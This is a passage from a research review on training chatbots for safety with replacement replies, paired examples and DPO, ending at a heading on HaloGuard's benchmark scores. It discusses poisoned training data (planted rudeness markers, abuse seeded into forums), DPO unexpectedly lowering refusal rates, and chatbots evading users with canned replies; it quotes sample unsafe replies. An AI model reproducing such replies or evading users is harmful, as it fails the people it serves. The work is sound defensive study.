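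They had trained the safety classifier on messages from the website, which raised its unsafe-class F1 on such messages from 51.4% to 98.4%. Part of that gain arose because the old classifier had been screening the live chatbot, so the unsafe replies that reached users were the ones it had missed. Xu and colleagues say the new classifier does as well as the old one on public datasets. This is true for three of the four they list, but on the messages that crowdworkers wrote to fool Dinan and colleagues' classifier, F1 fell from 86.2% to 78.7%.

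The full-size model, BlenderBot 3x, has 175 billion parameters. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies good and 0.4% inappropriate, compared with 85.3% and 1.3% for BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues attribute these gains to three rounds of training on good and bad replies. They don't mention training the full-size model on canned replies, so its results are not evidence for baked-in safety.

### Replies borrowed from other conversations

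A template reply can mention the user's topic without saying anything about it. Real replies to similar messages could be more informative, and every large dialogue dataset contains many of them. TEMP, a method Liang and colleagues proposed in 2023, finds these replies without safety labels. It assumes that unsafe replies to a given kind of message are few and unlike the rest.

For each training example, TEMP collects up to 150 conversations with similar contexts and groups their replies by meaning. It then draws a replacement reply from these groups, favouring the largest. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user writes about wanting to die and the recorded reply is "That's a good idea." The alternatives from similar conversations include "Have you sought any professional help?"

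Drawing each group in proportion to its size would not help, because unsafe replies would turn up as often as before. The method has to exaggerate the differences. Liang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Intrinsic Alignments within Text Corpus*, the 2025 version of the work, rename the method ISAAC and give the probability of drawing from group k as

pₖ = exp(dₖ / sτ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(dⱼ / sτ), where s = (d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ − dₙ)

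Here dₖ is the group's share of the replies, and d₁, d₂ and dₙ are the shares of the largest, second-largest and smallest groups. The setting τ controls how strongly the formula favours large groups. The term s strengthens this effect when the two largest groups are close in size, since the majority is then less clear.

Suppose three groups hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the replies, and τ is 0.2. Then s is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and the formula gives the groups sampling probabilities of 91%, 7.5% and 1.4%. This is a large improvement if the largest group is safe, but if it's unsafe, the share of unsafe replacements rises from 60% to at least 91%.

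Replacing replies both helped and hurt in Liang and colleagues' test with chatbots that book hotels and restaurants. They planted a marker standing for rudeness in some of the training replies, then counted the conversations in which it reappeared. With 10% of the data affected, a chatbot called SOLOIST produced the marker in 13.5% of conversations. Random replacements barely changed the rate (13.8%), while always drawing from the largest group lowered it to 2.5%. Drawing with the softer formula raised it to 26.8%, which Liang and colleagues attribute to data where safe replies were not a clear enough majority. SOLOIST completed 69.2% of its tasks with the largest-group method, against 69.4% before, so the replacements had kept nearly all the useful information. However, a planted marker is much easier to count than a real insult, and probably easier to remove.

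For ordinary conversation, Liang and colleagues used DiaSafety. They trained T5-small, a small text-to-text model, to turn a reply into several of the replies that TEMP had drawn for it. A safety classifier then flagged unsafe replies, and either a template or the trained rewriter replaced them. This allows a direct comparison of canned and borrowed replies:

| Replies | Replacement for flagged replies | Safe | "Engaging" | Diversity (entropy) |
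|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in DiaSafety | None | 54.3% | 42.4% | 9.14 |
| Recorded in DiaSafety | Template | 79.6% | 25.5% | 8.08 |
| Recorded in DiaSafety | TEMP | 77.2% | 48.8% | 8.68 |
| Written by BlenderBot | None | 54.8% | 65.7% | 7.22 |
| Written by BlenderBot | Template | 64.0% | 41.1% | 4.29 |
| Written by BlenderBot | TEMP | 57.9% | 68.1% | 6.79 |

TEMP kept the replies varied, as intended, with little loss of safety on the recorded replies. On BlenderBot's replies, safety rose by only 3.1 points with TEMP, compared with 9.2 points with the template.

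The "engaging" score comes from a classifier trained to recognise positive sentiment, so it may only show that the borrowed replies were more cheerful. The safety scores for new replies are probably too high. People checked only the replies that an automatic judge had flagged, not those it passed, and in the 2025 version that judge was right just 81% of the time.

The rewriter was also trained without labels. When 4% of its training data was unsafe, it made 78.2% of DiaSafety's unsafe test replies safe, but this fell to 43.7% when 30% of the data was unsafe. Its replies were least varied when its safety score was highest, with entropy dropping from 8.65 to 4.58. The replacements had apparently converged on a few common phrases, a weakness of canned replies that TEMP was meant to avoid.

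The 2025 paper applies the method to language models of that period, using the contexts of DiaSafety's unsafe examples. The share of safe replies rose from 77.6% to 84.8% for GPT-4, from 48.5% to 58.1% for the smaller Llama 3 and from 74.3% to 75.6% for Claude. Phi-3, already at 93.6%, did not improve. For all five models tested, the new replies were less varied. The user's message was also harder to guess from them, which suggests that they fitted the conversation less closely. For the closed models at least, a separate rewriter changed the replies after the chatbot wrote them, so those gains don't show what retraining the chatbot on borrowed replies would do.

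### When a borrowed reply meets a new context

Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*, retrained a chatbot on replies reused from existing dialogue. They worked with DiaSafety, whose training portion has about 9,000 examples, and used 2,000 examples to train a safety classifier that was right 75% of the time. For each example the classifier marked unsafe, they searched the replies it marked safe for one that suited the user's message.

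The experiments used two search methods, BM25 and SBERT. BM25 looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. SBERT compares embeddings, so it can match texts with similar meanings but different words. In one exchange, a parent of four says the children's father "was removed because of substantial abuse" and the recorded reply is "That's a great story." BM25 matched the word "full" and returned a remark about shoes and a full face mask, while SBERT found a reply that urged the parent to get help and focus on the children.

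Three volunteers rated 50 examples from each version of the test data. These are averages of their ratings:

| Test data | Unsafe replies | Relevant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 95% |
| BM25 replacements | 11% | 73% |
| SBERT replacements | 13% | 91% |

More than a tenth of the replies were still unsafe after replacement, even though the classifier had labeled every reply in the pool safe. The classifier misjudged some of these. Others may have been safe in their original conversations but became unsafe when they followed a different message, as "I think so" can. Ajayi and colleagues note that most of the remaining unsafe replies gave medical advice.

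They then trained three copies of a 90-million-parameter BlenderBot, each on one version of the data plus ordinary small talk. They report only precision and recall for 50 replies from each copy, but those figures imply that 9 replies were unsafe after training on the original data, 1 after BM25 replacements and 4 after SBERT replacements. These samples support the claim that the BM25 replacements helped, but are too small to rank the two search methods.

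The BM25 copy had the lowest count, but its replies were sometimes safe only in the sense that they weren't toxic. When a 22-year-old wrote about being fed up with the world and wanting to die, the copy trained on the original data replied, "I think of that all the time." The BM25 copy replied that it didn't know what the user meant. The SBERT copy said it was sorry and hoped the user would feel better soon. The BM25 reply would pass a toxicity test, but ignoring the user's despair is harmful under DiaSafety's guidelines.

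Making replacement replies more relevant can also make them unsafe. One DiaSafety user mentions a stereotype that Chinese students cheat a lot. SBERT's replacement reply discusses an exam "where cheating is endemic" and objects to testing new anti-cheating measures on only one group of students. This reply is more relevant than BM25's, as Ajayi and colleagues say, but a chatbot that gave it would be going along with the stereotype.

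### Replies written by a language model

A language model can write a new reply for each context, which avoids having to find a suitable one in the data. *TuneShield* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to protect developers who adapt a language model to conversations they don't fully trust. The conversations might come from a forum where someone has planted abuse. Earlier research had found that a chatbot could become toxic when just 1% of its training examples were toxic.

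TuneShield first uses a safety-trained language model, such as Llama 2 Chat, to find toxic examples. The prompt contains a conversation and a question about whether it would be safe to write the next turn. If the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5, TuneShield treats the example as toxic. Cheruvu and colleagues report that this beats toxicity detectors from OpenAI and Perspective API by up to 28.4%.

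TuneShield then replaces the toxic examples with synthetic conversations, which Cheruvu and colleagues call healing data. They consider both canned refusals and replies written to show qualities such as empathy. In their example of the second kind, a user asks, "What if we legalize hate crimes?" The reply declines to promote hate, recommends inclusivity and respect, and asks whether there is anything else to discuss. It is more specific than a canned refusal, but like the templates in the experiments with the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, it names the problem and then offers to change the subject.

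When the classifier makes mistakes, toxic replies that it misses stay in the training data as examples to imitate, and harmless replies that it flags are removed. Cheruvu and colleagues report that TuneShield reduces toxicity and preserves the quality of conversation even with an imperfect or biased classifier. After the ordinary training, TuneShield has a further stage that teaches the chatbot to prefer healing replies to toxic ones, and they credit this stage with letting a few detected examples influence the chatbot's behaviour more broadly. Their claim about imperfect classifiers therefore applies to the healing data and the further stage together, and it doesn't establish that replacing replies would be enough.

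Critique and revision, the first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, trains a chatbot on revised versions of unsafe replies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took a chatbot that had been trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The chatbot criticised each of its answers in light of a written principle, revised it, and repeated the process with other principles. The researchers then trained a new chatbot on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. Crowdworkers who compared the two chatbots judged the new one less harmful but also less helpful.

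A revision can keep the useful parts of an answer, but the method doesn't require it to stay close to the original wording. Revisions can range from removing a single sentence to replacing the whole answer with a refusal, so the results don't isolate the effect of minimal edits. SafeConv's rewriter comes closer to editing because it learned from human corrections, but Zhang and colleagues used it to fix chatbots' existing replies and did not retrain the chatbots on its output.

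### Evasion and unsafe premises

None of these studies compares minimal edits with full replacements on the same data. Liang and colleagues compared templates with borrowed replies, and Ajayi and colleagues compared two ways of borrowing, but both used only new replies as replacements. Comparing results across studies won't show which method works better either, because the chatbots range from 90 million parameters to GPT-4 and each team used a different judge.

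The experiments show that canned replies teach a chatbot to change the subject whenever a conversation becomes difficult, even if nothing unsafe has been said. Even where a canned reply is appropriate, it doesn't address what the user said. When a user told Xu and colleagues' original BlenderBot that old people are gross, it agreed. With a safety classifier added, it suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan, which avoided endorsing the insult but gave the user no hint that anything was wrong with it.

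Training a generator on a lightly edited reply can reinforce any harm in the words the editor left unchanged, because training raises the probability of every word in the reply. In one DiaSafety example, a user asks about medicine for a mild case of Covid, and the reply suggests Zoloft or Xanax, which are psychiatric drugs. Changing the drug names to a common painkiller would be a small edit and would make the reply much less alarming. But it would still teach the chatbot to recommend medicines without the expertise to do so, which is why DiaSafety labels the reply unsafe. A safe version has to drop the recommendation and perhaps suggest asking a pharmacist, which leaves little of the original reply.

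In SafeConv's donut exchange, by contrast, removing the insult was enough. So the best amount of editing probably depends on the kind of harm, and an average over a whole dataset could hide that.

SafeConv has some of the data needed for a controlled comparison of safe replacements. Researchers could train copies of one chatbot on replacements for SafeConv's unsafe replies, varying only the type of replacement: a minimal edit, a newly written reply or a canned one. Besides toxicity, they would need to measure how often each copy avoids a harmless question and how often it accepts a harmful premise. The toxicity classifiers used in the studies above would measure both poorly, because they are as likely to rate a polite evasion safe as a good answer, and they can miss a politely worded stereotype.

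## Experiments that train chatbots on safe and unsafe replies together

Training a chatbot only on the safe reply in each pair can fail to remove the insult, or can make it more likely. Suppose a chatbot begins its reply to the angry man in the donut exchange with "You are" 10% of the time and continues with "a fool" half of those times, so the insult has a probability of 5%. After training on "You are too impulsive", it might begin with "You are" 30% of the time and continue with "a fool" in 30% of those cases. "A fool" now follows "You are" less often, but the overall probability of the insult has risen to 9%. A canned reply is less likely to have this effect because it doesn't start with the same words as the insult.

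Keeping the unsafe reply as a negative example lets training lower its probability directly. The methods differ in which probabilities they lower and which ones rise as a result.

### Penalising unsafe words

Unlikelihood training, the simplest method, adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each word of the unsafe reply, where p is the probability the model gives that word. The loss for "fool" is 0.92 if p is 0.6 but only 0.02 if p is 0.02, so training concentrates on unsafe words that the model would probably use. The probability taken from these words goes mostly to other words that were already likely, which could include "idiot".

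The Cringe loss, which Xu and colleagues used to discourage misplaced canned replies, comes from Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*. For each word of the unsafe reply, the formula is

loss = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

Here s⁻ is the model's score for the unsafe word, before it converts scores into probabilities, and s⁺ is its score for the likely alternative that training promotes instead. If "fool" scores 3 and the alternative scores 1, the loss is 2.13. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to 0.13. At the same time, the model trains on the safe replies in the ordinary way.

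The alternative comes from the model, so it could also be an insult. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model can already supply reasonable candidates. A minimal edit would remove the guesswork where the unsafe and edited replies diverge, because it supplies safe wording at that point.

DIRECTOR, a design by Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, adds a classifier to the generator itself. At each position, the ordinary output layer gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A second layer, the classifier head, estimates for every word how likely the reply is to be safe if that word comes next. The chatbot multiplies the two:

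P(word) ∝ P_LM(word) × P_safe(word)^γ

The setting γ controls the classifier's influence. Suppose the language model's probability is 0.6 for "fool" and 0.1 for "bit", while the classifier head's safety score is 0.05 for "fool" and 0.9 for "bit". With γ at 1, each word's probability is multiplied by its safety score, giving 0.03 for "fool" and 0.09 for "bit", so "bit" becomes three times as likely as "fool".

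Labelling a whole message unsafe also labels its harmless words, such as "you", as unsafe. In a minimal pair, the words before the edit would carry both labels equally often, so the classifier head could tell the replies apart only from the edit onwards. SafeConv's annotators marked the specific words that were harmful, and DIRECTOR can learn from such word-level labels.

Both teams tested their methods on a BlenderBot with 400 million parameters that had learned from Reddit. They trained it on labelled Wikipedia comments, Dinan and colleagues' messages and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, then had it answer toxic Wikipedia comments. A safety classifier judged the replies. The last column gives their overlap in wording with human replies in small talk, on a scale of 0 to 100. These are Adolphs and colleagues' figures:

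| Method | Replies classified as safe | Word overlap in small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 15.9 |
| Separate classifier picks the best of several replies | 74.6% | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 16.4 |
| Cringe loss, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 |
| Cringe loss, repeated | 99.9% | 16.6 |

In Arora and colleagues' own test, the classifier gave DIRECTOR a score of 90.3%. People rated it lower, judging 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of the original chatbot's (36%). DIRECTOR was also fast, taking 0.32 seconds per example. The original took 0.23 seconds, and two methods that run a separate classifier at every word took 2.0 and 3.7 seconds.

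For the repeated version of the Cringe loss, the trained chatbot answered the training prompts again, a classifier labelled its new replies, and these were added to the training data. The 99.9% result is weaker evidence because it was measured with the same classifier, a problem that also affects the test of SafeConv's rewriter. However, the method also did better when scored with Perspective API, which was not used in training.

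The published examples suggest another reason for caution, because the chatbot's replies are safe but evade the user's message much as a canned reply does. When a user writes "God, I just hate them so much. Lets hope they die", the chatbot says it is sorry to hear that and asks about the user's hobbies. It answers an obscene message by saying it is sorry the user feels that way, asking about pets and mentioning its cat.

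In both experiments, the safe and unsafe examples were unpaired and came from different conversations. The original chatbot in the table had no extra training on safe examples, so the gains combine the effects of the extra safe examples and the unsafe ones.

### Steering between a safe and an unsafe model

Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, made the missing comparison. Their method, LOT, first trains one auxiliary chatbot on safe turns and another on unsafe turns. As the main chatbot trains, both auxiliary models also predict the next word, and the loss is

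J = ξL − γD(p, p_unsafe) + λD(p, p_safe)

L is the ordinary training loss, p is the set of probabilities the main chatbot gives to every possible next word, and D measures how different two sets of probabilities are. Training moves the chatbot's predictions towards the safe model's and away from the unsafe model's. If γ and λ are equal and the two auxiliary models give the same probabilities for the next word, the two extra terms cancel. LOT can therefore focus training on words that separate safe from unsafe speech without anyone writing matched pairs.

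The measure D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two. It can't exceed 1 (with base-2 logarithms), so the chatbot can't lower its loss indefinitely by moving further from the unsafe model.

Khalatbari and colleagues used a small BlenderBot and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. These are toxicity scores from an automatic classifier, where lower is better:

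| Training | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 3.130 |
| Fine-tuned on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 2.825 |
| Fine-tuned on its safe turns only | 1.163 |
| LOT, only towards the safe model | 1.229 |
| LOT, only away from the unsafe model | 1.270 |
| LOT, both | 0.610 |

Training on safe turns alone accounts for most of the improvement. Neither half of LOT beat safe-turn training, but the two together nearly halved its score. This is the clearest evidence here that negative examples provide a benefit that more safe examples don't. However, it comes from a single small model. Human raters compared LOT only with Defender, an earlier method, and the chatbot fine-tuned on the full dataset. They found LOT safer than both, but they didn't rate the version trained on safe turns alone, its closest competitor.

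### Ranking whole replies

Socially aware contrastive learning compares replies as wholes. Das and Srihari (2024), in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, had a separate model write unsafe replies to each context and added replies from the chatbot in training. A program ranked these candidates, and the loss for each pair of them was

max(0, cos(context, worse) − cos(context, better) + τ)

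The cosine compares the model's internal vector for the context with its vector for a reply. The loss reaches zero once the better reply is closer to the context than the worse one by at least the margin τ. The loss doesn't identify which word made a reply unsafe. The model learns wording from ordinary training on the recorded reply, which continues alongside this loss.

A candidate's rank depends on its word overlap with the recorded reply, multiplied by a classifier's probability that it is socially acceptable. This formula could rank an unsafe minimal edit above a safe reply. Suppose an unsafe candidate differs from the recorded safe reply by one insult, so its overlap is 0.8, and the classifier gives it a 20% chance of being acceptable. It would score 0.16. A safe candidate in different words, with an overlap of 0.1 and a 90% chance, would score 0.09, so training would favour the insulting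 reply.

Das and Srihari trained T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, first on constructive replies to problematic remarks (the ProsocialDialog dataset) and then on everyday conversations about feelings. A classifier flagged 0.9% of its replies as needing intervention, compared with 6.5% after ordinary training on the same two datasets. The figure was 4.9% without the generated unsafe replies, and 1.7% with a different contrastive loss and no first stage, so the unsafe examples seem to have mattered more than the way they were used. Removing the step that reranked finished replies with a classifier doubled the figure to 1.8%, so part of the gain came from reranking.

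Human raters judged T5-base more prosocial than a 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot trained on ProsocialDialog in 40% of cases and less prosocial in 17%, with ties in the rest. In one printed example, contrastive training changed a 3-billion-parameter chatbot's reply as little as a minimal edit would. A user planned to keep $20 that a clerk had handed over by mistake, and the chatbot called this "a good idea" and added that honesty is important. After the training, it called the plan "a bad idea" and kept the rest of its reply.

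### Direct preference optimisation

All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. For larger language models, the usual way to learn from pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. It needs no separate reward model. Each training example has a context x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, and the loss is

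−log σ(β[log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)])

Here p is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

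A reply's log probability is the sum of its words' log probabilities, so any opening words the two replies share cancel out exactly. With "You are too impulsive" and "You are a fool", the loss depends only on what follows "You are". Words that both replies use later, such as the donut reply's advice against going to war, don't cancel exactly because the model predicts them after different openings.

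DPO data for safety usually consists of ranked whole replies. *UNIWIZ* (Das and Srihari, 2024) used DPO to train Mistral 7B on 10,000 such examples, based on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The model's average on six general benchmarks rose from 61.9 to 64.6, but none of these benchmarks measures how a chatbot answers a hostile user.

### When the safe reply becomes less likely

DPO rewards a model for making the safe reply more likely relative to the unsafe one, which can happen even as both become less likely. Suppose each reply starts with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the safe one to 0.05 and the unsafe one to 0.01. The log of their ratio rises from 0 to 1.61, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616, even though the safe reply is half as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the safe reply had risen to 0.25 and the unsafe one had fallen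 to 0.05.

In the first case, the two replies' combined probability drops from 0.20 to 0.06. The other 0.14 goes to other replies, and the training loss doesn't depend on whether those replies are safe.

Lowering the unsafe reply's probability also widens the gap more than raising the safe reply's by the same amount. Cutting it from 0.10 to 0.02 adds as much to the log ratio as raising the safe reply's from 0.10 to 0.50. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the more general point that the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected reply's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. In the training curves of *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, standard DPO produced a gap of about 27 between the two replies' scores, and about 25 of that came from lowering the rejected reply's score.

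Near-identical pairs could make this worse because the words they share get no protection. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves a version of this for a toy model that ignores word order and context. Suppose such a model knows only the words "you", "are", "so", "careless" and "stupid", all equally likely. It gives "you are so careless" and "you are so stupid" a probability of 0.0016 each. DPO raises the score of "careless", lowers that of "stupid" and leaves the rest alone. Once it has moved each score by 2, the probabilities are:

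| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| you are so careless | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |
| you are so stupid | 0.0016 | 0.00001 |
| careless careless careless careless | 0.0016 | 0.24 |

The safe reply has lost more than half its probability, and the most likely output is one word repeated. Real language models take context into account and wouldn't fail this crudely.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, blamed the problem in real models on pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one reply into the other. Minimal edits have a small edit distance by design. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the gap if the preferred reply has become less likely than it was at the start:

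gap − λ × max(0, log p₀(y⁺|x)/p(y⁺|x))

In the numerical example, halving the safe reply's probability adds a penalty of 0.69λ, which exceeds the gain of 1.61 when λ is above about 2.3. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, reports that the method outperformed standard DPO, particularly on pairs with small edit distances. But the penalty only discourages a decline in the preferred reply's probability. *Rethinking DPO* objects that training can still reduce the loss by making the rejected reply less likely without making the preferred one more likely.

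### Similar replies and lost refusals

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the preferred reply's probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the lost probability goes to replies that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% and raised the probability of other words, including "Yes". Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39% and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

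A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal summary of the text with a vector for that word. DPO shifts the summary in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, and one number in these vectors measures negativity, with 0.8 for "No", 1.0 for "Never" and −1.0 for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is −0.2, so the summary shifts away from negativity. This lowers the scores of both "Never" and "No" and raises the score of "Yes".

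For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called CHES:

CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − S⁺·S⁺

S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the words of the preferred and rejected replies. Identical sums give a CHES score of 0, and unrelated ones give a strongly negative score. The team trained models on groups of 512 general chat examples that differed in how similar the paired replies were. Groups with higher CHES scores caused more likelihood displacement. Edit distance didn't predict displacement, which is evidence against Pal and colleagues' explanation. However, two answers to an ordinary chat prompt usually differ in hundreds of words, so this test may be weak evidence about pairs that differ in two.

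The safety experiment used unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse. For each request, Razin and colleagues sampled two replies from the model and marked refusals as preferred. If both replies were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them. Although the training favored refusals, DPO lowered the refusal rate on these same requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the smaller Gemma 2B.

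This result is often relevant to safety training, but the experiment didn't test safe edits. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one safe reply to another. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores. An accurate safe edit and the unsafe reply it came from resemble those pairs because they include one reply of each kind, but they also resemble the troublesome pairs because they share most of their wording. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two similarities.

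The finding is more worrying for failed label flips, which give DPO two unsafe replies with one marked as preferred. Razin and colleagues trained the models separately on pairs in which neither reply was a refusal, and refusal rates fell then too. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that DPO makes strong updates when the model ranks a pair the opposite way from its label, which is likely when the label is wrong. A bad edit could therefore influence the chatbot more than a good one.

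### Repairs

Razin and colleagues' own remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back. This remedy is a poor fit for a dataset of minimal edits because it could discard the closest pairs, which the editing was meant to produce.

An alternative is to add an ordinary training loss on the safe reply to the DPO loss. In the numerical example, halving the safe reply's probability raises the ordinary loss by 0.69 and lowers the DPO loss by only 0.08, so it increases the total loss if the ordinary loss has a weight of more than about 0.11. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, adding the ordinary loss also prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering raised refusal rates further.

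Later work confirms the effect but does not agree on how to prevent it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that both replies can become less likely in a 410-million-parameter model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding ordinary training largely suppressed the decline, but it did not include a run without that addition for comparison. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), the same kind of addition roughly halved the model's scores on two measures of alignment compared with plain DPO. That study argues for changing how the model trains on difficult pairs instead of filtering them out.

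*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the objective measures distance from the starting model. It derives a condition that any such measure must meet to prevent displacement, but doesn't prove that meeting it is enough. Its new loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in practice and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. A broader comparison by Li (2026), cited in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found that none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correcting for the number of comparisons.

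The cause is also disputed. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists similar replies as one proposed explanation, alongside limited model capacity, the training that precedes DPO and interference between examples. It notes that displacement is especially damaging in mathematics, where few answers are correct. A chatbot usually has many safe ways to answer, so some displacement might do no harm. But there are fewer safe replies to a message about suicide, and displacement could make a fluent reply that misses the point more likely.

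### The case for close pairs

When a safe and an unsafe reply open with the same words, those words cancel out in DPO's comparison. This leaves them unprotected, but it also makes close pairs informative, because the model can't widen the gap between the replies by changing the probability of their shared opening. If the safe reply also differs from an insult in length, topic and style, DPO may teach the chatbot those differences instead of what makes the reply safe.

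Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measured this tradeoff in general chat. They scored each pair by

(σ(r) − 0.5) ÷ (e + d + 1)

where r is how much better a reward model rates the preferred reply, e is the edit distance and d is the difference between the replies' log probabilities before training. Datasets with higher average scores produced better chatbots, with a correlation of 0.59. Edit distance alone had a correlation of −0.51, so closer pairs went with better results. When Huang and Goyal rebuilt three kinds of dataset by choosing the highest-scoring pair of replies for each prompt, performance improved in all three.

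The measure also separates good edits from failed ones. In one of their datasets, the average edit distance was 427 and the average difference in log probability was 32, so the denominator was about 460. A minimal edit with an edit distance of 4 and a difference of 2 would have a denominator of 7, and its score would be about 66 times as high for the same improvement in quality. A failed label flip would bring little or no improvement, so its score would be near zero however few words changed. (The benefit levelled off at high scores, so a score 66 times as high doesn't promise a proportionate gain.)

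The worst results in these experiments came from always preferring a stronger model's reply to a weaker one's. On one benchmark, this rule lowered a small Llama model's win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%. The trained models also picked up stylistic habits from the stronger model, such as using emojis. Rewrites could have the same effect if they always come from one language model and always count as the preferred reply.

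Close pairs can also be used without DPO. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) keeps the model's text up to the point where it went wrong and applies ordinary training to the corrected words alone. For the donut reply, that would mean training the chatbot to continue "You are" with "too impulsive". The loss directly rewards the safe words but not the shared opening, so it avoids making "You are a fool" more likely by making "You are" more likely. The method is for reasoning, not safety, and the paper leaves a comparison with DPO on the same edits to future work.

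For safety, the evidence favours close pairs only if the edits are safe and the objective keeps the safe reply's probability from falling. None of these experiments trained a chatbot on checked minimal edits of its own unsafe replies, so the size of the danger is unknown. Anyone who tries this with DPO should track the safe reply's probability during training, because it can collapse even while the gap between the two replies widens. They should also sample new replies from the trained chatbot, since the lost probability may have moved to replies that appear in no training pair.

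## What developers of current guard models report

Developers of guard models now use language models to write hundreds of thousands of training examples, and they put much of their effort into safe texts that look unsafe. For HaloGuard and SingGuard-NSFA, both from 2026, developers produced these texts in pairs. They explain how they made the pairs but don't report an ablation, which would mean retraining the same model without the pairs to see how much they contributed.

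### HaloGuard's benign twins

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July report from the company Astroware AI, describes two guard models with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. They classify a user's prompt before it reaches the chatbot and do not check the reply. They are designed to flag only requests for harmful help, so a user who swears at the chatbot without asking for anything gets a score near zero. HaloGuard would not catch the insult in SafeConv's donut exchange, because the chatbot wrote it and it contains no request.

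The training data starts from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories, which cover harmful subjects, the legitimate uses closest to them and ordinary topics. The entry on using accelerants for arson lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, such as "pour pattern" and "ignition point". It also lists the legitimate requests that a classifier would most easily confuse with arson, including analyzing a fire investigation report and giving advice on lighting campfires.

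A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a benign version of it together. The benign version keeps the topic and as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible but changes the intent, using one of nine legitimate angles, such as a legal, historical, journalistic or forensic one. Each benign counterpart in the policy cites four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or datasets, and a search-based check corrected the roughly 3% of citations that were wrong. If a harmful subcategory has no benign counterpart, the software that assembles the data stops with an error.

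The developers drew their training data from a pool that held 155,769 benign twins. In that pool, 231,231 records belonged to some kind of pair. If these include all the twins, they include at most 75,462 harmful prompts, which is too few to give each twin its own partner. The one-to-one rule therefore seems to apply to subcategories and not to individual prompts.

The developers want each of these benign twins to be "a plausible deployment prompt rather than a perturbed artifact", so the twins are not minimal edits like Kaushik and colleagues' edited film reviews, which the developers cite as a precedent. Changing two words in a request for help with arson might produce a harmless sentence that nobody would type. A question about pour patterns is more plausible because fire investigators do ask about them.

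Making the prompts realistic means that the two in a pair differ in more than intent. If benign twins often mention a statute and harmful prompts rarely do, a classifier could learn to treat statutes as a sign of safety. The developers report several controls against such artefacts, including applying the same disguises to both sides of a pair. Howard and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with their loose film reviews, which helped a classifier on most unfamiliar sources but prepared it less well for close edits.

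The developers also distinguish two kinds of false positive. In the first, the guard flags a safe prompt because it is close to a forbidden subject, as when a clinician asks about eating disorders. The twins and other safe prompts on sensitive subjects are meant to prevent this. In the second, the guard flags an ordinary request because of its aggressive tone or odd formatting. For these cases, they added everyday prompts about subjects like cooking and programming, and steered many of them towards phrases that also occur in harmful requests. Of the 1.26 million prompts in the final dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are safe but close to a forbidden subject, and 17% are everyday requests. The benchmark results combine both kinds of error in one false positive rate, so they don't show which problem the data solved.

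### HaloGuard's benchmark scores

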